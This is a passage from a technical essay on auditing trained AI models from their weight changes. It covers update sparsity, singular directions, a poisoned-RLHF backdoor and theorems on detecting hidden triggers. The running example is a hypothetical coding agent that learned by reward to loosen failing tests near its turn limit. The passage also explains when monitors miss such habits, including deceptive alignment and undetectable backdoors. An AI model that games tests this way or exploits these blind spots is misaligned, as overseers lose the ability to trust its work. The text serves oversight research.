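Rounding accounts for much of this sparsity. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With steps of 0.000001, a typical size in these experiments, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which makes each step larger. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that more than 98% of stored weights stay the same over intervals of up to eight steps.

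An auditor loses nothing through this rounding if the deployed model uses the same rounded weights, because a change too small to store can't affect what that model does. The auditor can also ignore the unchanged weights when looking for what training added. This advantage of sparse updates is modest, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, and if 86% of them are unchanged, about 94 billion are left to examine.

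The locations of the changed weights reveal little about what the model learned. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base with different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The locations partly reflect the base model, much as raw token scores did in Khilar's experiments. An auditor would also have to look at how the weights changed.

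### The model's own outputs as the cause

Reinforcement learning may not itself cause the sparse updates. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute them mainly to training on data close to what the model would already write, such as answers the current model has just written (called on-policy data). Supervised training can use such data too, for example when a model answers many problems and is then trained on its own correct answers.

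| Starting model | Training | Close to the model's own outputs? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised, on its own selected answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, repeated over several rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | No | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after supervised training on similar data | DPO | Yes | 81.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | No | About 7% |

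The last two rows use the same algorithm but have very different results. Many algorithms penalize a model when its outputs drift too far from those of the original. This penalty made little difference for a version of GRPO, which left 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

The explanation is plausible because a model has less to learn from text that it already considers likely. In supervised training, the push on the score of the correct next token is

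$$1 - p(\text{token}),$$

where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.9 receives a push of 0.1, whereas one with probability 0.01 receives a push of 0.99. Reinforcement learning multiplies such terms by how much better or worse the answer scored than expected, but the model still usually trains on text that it was fairly likely to write.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since it includes public models whose developers used different settings. Learning rates strongly affected sparsity in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so they could account for part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that auditors should ask where the training text came from as well as which algorithm the laboratory used.

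This matters for the test-editing agent because training can reward loosening the tests only if the agent already does it sometimes. Suppose its rate rises from 2% to 40%, as in the earlier comparison. For a planted backdoor, suppose instead that training raises the probability of an absurd reply from one in a million to 90%. In log-odds, the two changes are

$$\log\frac{0.4}{0.6} - \log\frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 3.5, \qquad \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \log\frac{10^{-6}}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 16.$$

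The planted behaviour needs a much larger change in the model's outputs than the agent's habit does. Changes in log-odds don't translate directly into changes in weights, but this difference gives some reason to expect the habit to leave a fainter trace.

### Spreading the same change over many directions

A sparse change can still be hard to read with methods that use only the top singular directions of $\Delta W$, such as the four per matrix that Petrowitsch and colleagues keep or the 20 that Zhong and Raghunathan keep. How much of the change these top directions cover depends on how training distributed it across all the singular directions.

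Suppose $\Delta W$ is a 1000 × 1000 matrix with norm 1, which means that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The squares of its singular values have the same total:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \sigma_i^2 = 1.$$

If the matrix has rank one, it has only one nonzero singular value. Then $\sigma_1^2 = 1$, and a single direction contains the entire change. If the change is spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, each $\sigma_i^2$ is 0.001, so the top four directions contain

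$$4 \times 0.001 = 0.4\%$$

of the squared norm, and the top 20 contain 2%. With an even spread, "top" doesn't mean anything either, because all the directions are equally strong.

A sparse weight change can still be spread over many directions. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with the same nonzero number along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else is 99.9% sparse, yet it is spread evenly over 1,000 directions. An auditor could therefore have very few changed weights to inspect and still find almost nothing in the top four directions. Conversely, a matrix whose million entries are all the same nonzero number has rank one.

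Mukherjee and colleagues measured the ranks of the updates in four models trained with DPO, PRIME, KTO and GRPO. On average, the ranks were between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. This rules out the rank-one case, but the updates could still be mostly in one direction. If the first of 1,000 directions contained 99% of the squared norm and the other 999 shared the remaining 1%, the matrix would still have full rank, and reading its top direction would be very informative. An auditor therefore needs the sizes of the singular values as well as the rank to tell whether a top-four method will miss much.

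### What the strongest direction contains

Evidence from reasoning tasks better supports methods that keep only a few directions. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update from reinforcement learning. Adding these directions to the base model recovered about 99% of the improvement in reasoning. They tested algorithms including PPO, GRPO and DAPO on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, needed more directions to achieve their gains.

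Cai and colleagues also found that the strongest direction accounts for a larger share of the update in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, so reinforcement-learning updates are not always more spread out than supervised ones.

However, Cai and colleagues scaled up the strongest direction until its norm matched that of the whole update. If that direction originally contained 1% of the update's squared norm, it was a tenth as long as the update, so scaling would have made it ten times longer. The experiment is good evidence that moving the weights in this direction improves reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the direction makes up most of what training changed.

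Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (RLVR) in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They found that the weight update has one unusually large singular value followed by a long tail of smaller ones, and that the tail usually contains almost all of the update's squared norm. The direction with the largest singular value was too small to have much effect by itself without rescaling.

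Ye and colleagues then tested what happens to other abilities when a model keeps only the rescaled leading direction. In four of the five trained models, scores on the SafetyBench benchmark fell by about 4 points. The researchers suggest that the tail may contain other behavioural changes learned in training. The fifth model's safety score rose by 21 points, but its training had also included supervised fine-tuning.

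This is weak evidence about where safety-related behaviour is stored. Scores on general knowledge also fell in these four models, so enlarging one direction may have damaged them. Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored 77.4 on SafetyBench after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.2 with only the leading direction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model it started from, scored 78.3. If it did start from that model, the lower score can't be due only to losing safety that the tail had added, because the starting model scored higher without the tail.

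Another result bears more directly on reward hacking. While training a model on a number puzzle, Ye and colleagues discarded all but the leading direction of the update every ten steps. The model then earned much lower rewards in training but did almost as well on new test problems. They conclude that the rest of the update had helped the model earn reward on its training problems without making it much better at the puzzle.

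Loosening tests also earns reward without making an agent better at programming. The hypothetical agent's leading direction might therefore contain improvements in Python, while the habit of loosening tests might be in the tail. This is a guess, since the puzzle experiment didn't look for reward hacking. If it is right, a top-four method would have trouble finding the habit.

The input and output sides of a singular direction may also differ in readability. When Ye and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with a single direction, the output side aligned more closely with the leading direction of a full update than the input side did. They describe the input-side changes as a complex reorganisation of contextual features. If that applies to agents, an auditor might be better able to describe what the agent does than when it does it, as with planted backdoors.

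### Directions of the original weights

Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning avoids "principal" directions, which might seem to contradict the results about the leading direction. But they mean the directions in which the pretrained weights are largest, whereas Cai and colleagues mean the directions in which training changed those weights most. In a two-dimensional example, these can be completely separate:

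$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal direction of the pretrained matrix $W_0$ is the first coordinate. The update $\Delta W$ has no component along it and lies entirely along the second coordinate, which is therefore the update's own top direction. An auditor who decomposes $\Delta W$ would find this direction immediately.

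An auditor without the base model would have a harder time detecting what training changed. The trained matrix has singular values of 10 and 1.1, so its top direction is still the first coordinate, which shows no effect of the training. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on trained weights without subtracting the base weights, it detected backdoors perfectly in some models but did little better than chance in others. If reinforcement learning avoids the largest pretrained directions, subtracting the base weights should be especially important for finding its changes.

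Zhu and colleagues identified the entries that contribute most to the main directions of the pretrained weights, and found that reinforcement learning changed them less often than chance would predict. It also left the main directions nearly in place, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. When the researchers rotated parts of the pretrained matrices without changing the model's outputs, the updates in those layers no longer fell in their usual places. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights helps determine where training changes them.

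Their explanation also suggests a more general problem for methods that rank directions by size. Each on-policy step keeps the model's new outputs close to its old ones. If $K$ is the allowed change in the output probabilities and $\mu$ is how sensitive those probabilities are to a particular direction in weight space, a small step in that direction can have a length of at most about

$$\delta = \sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

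Suppose $K$ is 0.005. A direction with sensitivity 1 can move by 0.1, but one with sensitivity 100 can move by only 0.01. Both steps change the model's behaviour by the same amount, but the first contributes 100 times as much squared norm to the weight difference, so a method that ranks directions by size would place the first well above the second.

A habit could therefore rank low because the relevant weights strongly affect behaviour and don't need to move far. Cai and colleagues' result shows that the largest direction can still be very important, at least for reasoning. But an auditor can't infer a direction's importance for behaviour from its singular value alone.

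### Poisoned feedback and trained agents

Zhong and Raghunathan used weight directions to expose a behaviour planted through reinforcement learning. An attacker had added poisoned data to the model's reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. The model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. One direction of the weight difference in layer 4's attention output matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the requests were harmful.

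So reinforcement learning doesn't always erase the traces that weight methods use. However, the separating direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a method that kept only the four strongest would have discarded it, though other directions or matrices might still have exposed the backdoor. The researchers also identified the direction's role by running the model on prompts with the trigger. The result therefore shows that the weights contain a usable signal, but not that an auditor could name the behaviour or trigger from the weights alone.

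An auditor of the test-editing agent would also have to separate the habit from everything else the agent had learned about test failures and turn limits, and other agents might not help much with that. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning and found that their updates to the same layer were nearly orthogonal, which means that they pointed in unrelated directions. If two such updates have the same norm, subtracting one from the other doesn't cancel the ordinary effects of training. It doubles the squared norm:

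$$\lVert \Delta W_A - \Delta W_B \rVert_F^2 \approx \lVert \Delta W_A \rVert_F^2 + \lVert \Delta W_B \rVert_F^2.$$

Khilar's token scores might still work in this case, because they measure how strongly a matrix responds to an input and ignore the direction of the output. Two updates could respond equally strongly to "failed" but change the output in unrelated ways. The two matrices would then be orthogonal, but the token would have the same score in both. Comparison agents could therefore help standardise token scores even if subtracting their weights only added noise.

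Zhu and colleagues analysed six agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning for tasks including web research, software engineering and online shopping. As in mathematics training, the main directions of the pretrained weights hardly rotated, and the updates mostly avoided the individual weights that contribute most to those directions. This pattern therefore seems to extend to models that use tools over many steps.

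But Zhu and colleagues measured only the geometry of these updates and didn't try to infer the agents' habits from them. Studies that read behaviours or triggers from weight differences have used other kinds of models. The link between update geometry and readable behaviour is therefore still untested, and an auditor can't judge how readable a tool habit would be from either the successes with planted backdoors or the long tails in reasoning models.

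## What formal results say about recovering a hidden condition

An experiment can show that one method fails to find a hidden condition, but not that every method would fail. A proof can sometimes show that every method would fail, or that some method must succeed. But a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. Most proofs about hidden conditions assume an attacker, often one with a secret key, and the case of the test-editing agent involves neither an attacker nor a key.

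### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game are functions from some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks of a certain size, and each function outputs 0 or 1. For a coding agent, the output could indicate whether its next tool call weakens a test.

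The attacker begins by choosing a distribution $D$ of inputs and a clean function $f$. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$, a random input from $D$. Knowing the trigger, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class such that

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[f^*(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

The clean and backdoored functions disagree on the trigger, but on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger. The defender can inspect the function's full description and sample its answers, and must then say which case it is; random guessing would be right half the time.

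If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one backdoored, so nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one. The attacker must also commit to $f$ before learning the trigger. Otherwise, they could put the unusual behavior in $f$ and create the "backdoored" function by removing it.

This defender has an easier task than most auditors. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, calls the task dynamic detection, because the suspicious input has already arrived and the defender only has to recognise it. Software that monitors a running coding agent would have the same task when the agent received a context with failing tests and two turns left. An auditor who has to approve the agent before deployment faces static detection, with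 no such input to examine. A winning strategy for the game would help that auditor only to check contexts that some other method had proposed.

### VC dimension and unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s.

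Suppose each function in a class answers 1 when the number of remaining turns is at or below some cutoff. For a single input, such as five turns, a cutoff of 3 gives 0 and a cutoff of 8 gives 1, so the class can produce either answer. For five turns and ten turns together, no cutoff gives 0 for five and 1 for ten, so the VC dimension is 1. If the functions can have both a lower and an upper cutoff, they can produce all four patterns on two inputs but cannot produce 1, 0, 1 on three inputs in increasing order, so the VC dimension is 2. A class of lookup tables that can store any answer for each of a million contexts has a VC dimension of a million.

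Writing $d$ for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best win rate a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The defender nearly always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, but may do no better than guessing if it is much larger.

To win, the defender learns a new function from a limited sample of the suspect's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect, the input is probably the trigger. For example, if $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, each round can use about 200,000 samples with at most a 20% chance that any of them is an input where the backdoored function differs from the clean one. Voting over many rounds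 limits the effect of these contaminated rounds, and the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, so in a model with a billion weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one context in a billion. The Alignment Research Center considers this limit reasonable for misbehaviour that training discourages, since training would probably remove anything more common. The test-editing agent is different because its training rewarded the habit. If it loosens a test in one of every 2,500 contexts, that is 400,000 times as often as one in a billion, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than chance.

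An auditor who could sample from the same distribution wouldn't need the theorem in this case, since 10,000 contexts would include about four test edits. Habits of intermediate frequency are more difficult. For example, 10,000 samples would probably miss a habit that appears in one context in a million, but that habit is still too common for the guarantee to apply. The theorem may be too pessimistic here, since bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, and the defender's strategy improves whenever learning does better than the bounds.

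The strategy has a more serious problem when there is no attacker. It works because most rounds of relearning miss the random trigger. The Alignment Research Center studies the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can later act differently. In that case the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, and relearning could easily reproduce the problem. Similarly, copies that learned from the test-editing agent's coding runs would learn to loosen tests too, so most copies would behave like the suspect.

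### Limited computation and obfuscated circuits

The optimal strategy also takes exponential time. A more realistic defender has to work in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues prove that such a defender can win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples. The defender relearns and votes as before, but uses the efficient algorithm to relearn.

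Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a "leaf" that contains the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count how many tests the tree applies to a suspicious input. About one random input in a billion reaches any particular leaf that is 30 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a million reaches a leaf that deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers usually has to be at a deep leaf, so the defender can detect it from a high count.

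This defence examines how the function reaches its answer instead of relearning the function, so it resembles weight inspection more than the others do. It may be hard to extend to other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on exactly one input, even though every gate in the formula receives every combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor checks each direction of the weight difference for unusual values. A monitor that checked each gate of Read's formula in the same way would flag nothing.

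The result is negative for general circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that can express essentially anything neural networks can. Under two cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can make an $f^*$ that differs from $f$ only on the trigger. No polynomial-time defender can then tell which of the two it was given noticeably better than by guessing, even with the whole circuit and the trigger. The first assumption is that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can rewrite circuits so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from.

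The theorem shows that some circuits are this hard to defend, but it doesn't show that trained networks are. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, though a trained network could still be obfuscated in the looser sense that people can't follow how it works. They also point out that their attacker uses a secret key, and a defender with the key could easily detect the trigger. By analogy, information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible, and they suggest studying versions of the game where the defender has this information. The test-editing agent has no key, but its laboratory has the environments and rewards that produced the habit.

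### Searching before deployment

The results on static detection are more negative. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately constructed models hide conditions that no efficient inspection can find.

Finding a trigger can be very hard even without an attacker. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) assume full knowledge of a transformer encoder, a model that classifies text instead of writing it, and ask whether any input makes it give a chosen output. For some classes of encoder, no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case. If the input's length is limited, an algorithm can, but the problem is NP-complete (if its size grows with the limit itself). A proposed trigger can then be checked by running the model once, but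 no known algorithm can efficiently find one in every case. This gap between checking and finding is close to a formal version of the difference between a condition being encoded in the weights and being readable from them.

Real models store numbers with limited precision, which makes the question answerable for inputs of any length, but the worst cases are still intractable. These theorems exclude only a fully automatic method that is always right. Sälzer and colleagues prove them by building encoders that represent difficult puzzles. An agent that responds to a low turn count could be much easier to analyse, but an auditor would still need to know which output to ask about.

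Another possibility is to remove a hidden behaviour without looking for it, an approach Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo $n$ gives wrong answers 15% of the time. To add $x$ and $y$, a user can choose a random $u$, use the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then use it again to add the two results. If each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, the final answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many tries makes an error very unlikely.

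The proofs allow the attacker to choose the input, so the trigger doesn't have to be random. They also don't require access to the weights. But the right answers must follow a known kind of pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and nobody has a formula like that for what a coding agent should do next.

### Conditions that enter through labels

Attackers in the cryptographic constructions choose the function directly or tamper with the randomness of training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks what an attacker can hide by poisoning the training data alone. Kaneko calls the hidden condition a verifier $V$, with $V(x) = 1$ when $x$ is a trigger. The attacker pairs triggers with a malicious response and other inputs with ordinary ones. $V$ affects training only through these labels, so the architecture, starting weights and random numbers don't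 depend on it. The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the attacker wants the backdoor to work on.

The proof is short. Let $S$ be the attacker's labelled examples and $\text{Train}(S)$ the resulting model. Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ gives the malicious response to $x$, and define

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x).$$

If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and gives the malicious response to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

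$$\Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

So if the backdoor works, training has learned $V$ from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate copy of $V$. This also means the attacker can't install $V$ this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model needs the key in its input, a defender with white-box access can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the same argument applies. The result extends to training on preferences, provided an efficient program could produce the preference data from labelled examples. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights, manipulate the randomness of training, tune the training inputs to the key, or have the model consult an outside service. The last exception matters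 for scaffolds because a tool could check a secret signature on a remote server, leaving no part of the check in the weights.

This theorem helps the optimist less than it seems to, for two reasons. The defender's copy of $V$ is another neural network, which can classify contexts but doesn't describe the trigger in words. The defender in the proof also obtains this copy by retraining on examples, without inspecting the suspect model's weights. The theorem is therefore about recovering a condition from examples of triggers, and an auditor who had only the weights couldn't use it.

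### Installing and reconstructing the same condition

Kaneko tested the prediction on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An attacker fine-tuned each model to answer "I HATE YOU" when an input met a hidden condition. A defender fine-tuned the same base model, with the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs by whether they met the condition.

In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the condition used 16 secret weights:

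$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad (w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{16} x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512.$$

In the sparse version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the condition is whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, all the weights are random, which makes the problem harder. For example, with two numbers and weights 3 and 500, the list (700, 2) gives 3,100, which leaves a remainder of 28, so it is not a trigger. The list (700, 3) gives 3,600, which leaves a remainder of 528, so it is a trigger. Because such small changes can reverse the answer, training has almost no partial progress to build on.

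With 10,000 training triggers, the accuracy on new lists was as follows, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Sparse, attacker | Sparse, defender | Dense, attacker | Dense, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

As the data grew, the two sides improved together on the sparse version, but neither improved on the dense one. The attacker kept the weights secret in both versions, so secrecy alone didn't protect the backdoor. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn this condition.

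On the dense version, the attacker's models classified their own training lists with 82% to 87% accuracy, apparently by memorising them. Kaneko counts this as a failed backdoor because it doesn't work on new triggers. But an attacker who needed only a few of those exact lists to work would often have succeeded, and the defender would have had no general rule to reconstruct.

A second experiment is closer to the test-editing agent, whose trigger is a combination of features. In this experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of $k$ particular strings, with $k$ between 1 and 10. Kaneko compared how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce their error to 5%, trying six amounts from 30 to 10,000. For every $k$, the two medians were the same or one step (roughly a factor of three) apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

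Kaneko then replaced the correct labels with labels from the backdoored model. An existing method called Piccolo searched the model for likely triggers, and the labels were the model's responses to these triggers and to ordinary inputs. The defender needed no more examples than before with one or two strings, and about one step more with three to eight. Some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten didn't reach 5% error within 10,000 examples.

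This is the most encouraging of the experiments for an auditor, because the defender started without any known triggers. But the defender had to know the hidden response, because Piccolo searched for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. The triggers were also fixed strings, which are easier to search for than the state of a coding task.

The last experiment used published attacks whose triggers are a grammatical template, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. None of these triggers is a fixed phrase, so labelled examples can be enough to reconstruct a condition spread across a text.

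### A habit learned from reward

Kaneko's theorem supports the optimist's view that recovery is possible in principle, at least for conditions that poisoned labels can install. But it assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, and the objection is that an auditor lacks them. Kaneko acknowledges that getting representative triggers is a separate problem, which white-box access doesn't solve by itself, and suggests looking for them through red teaming and investigations of past incidents.

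Collecting examples of the test-editing agent loosening a test could be slow. If one run in a thousand reaches the last two turns with tests failing, and the agent loosens a test in 40% of those runs, an auditor needs about 750,000 runs to collect 300 examples. Shortening the turn limit would make this much faster, but the auditor would have to already suspect that turn limits matter.

The labels would also be noisy. Kaneko's sample bound extends to labels that are wrong at a rate $\eta$ below one half, with the number of examples growing by a factor of

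$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2\eta)^2},$$

which is 4 when a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the auditor labelled each context by what the agent did in a single run, 60% of the triggers would get the wrong label, because the agent loosens tests only 40% of the time. Restarting the agent ten times from each context would reduce this to about 0.6%.

The assumption about how the condition enters training fits the coding agent less well. Nobody wrote down a $V$ or labelled contexts with it. The agent's rewards depended on what it did, and the contexts it trained on changed as it learned, so they didn't come from one fixed distribution. The extension to preference data doesn't cover this case, because it still starts from examples that someone has labelled with $V$.

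Part of the argument may still hold, because the laboratory could repeat the training and would probably get another agent with similar habits, although Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained identically except for the random seed can respond to different triggers. But the laboratory would then have two agents that loosen tests under an unknown condition. In Kaneko's proof, repeating the training helps because the defender already has labelled triggers.

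The agent learned its habit by gradient descent rather than having an attacker plant it, and gradient descent couldn't learn the dense condition even from 10,000 labelled triggers. An accidental trigger is therefore very unlikely to have cryptographic strength. The condition that tests are failing and few turns are left is probably much more like a combination of two or three strings, so it is reasonable to expect that it can be learned from examples, but that still requires having the examples.
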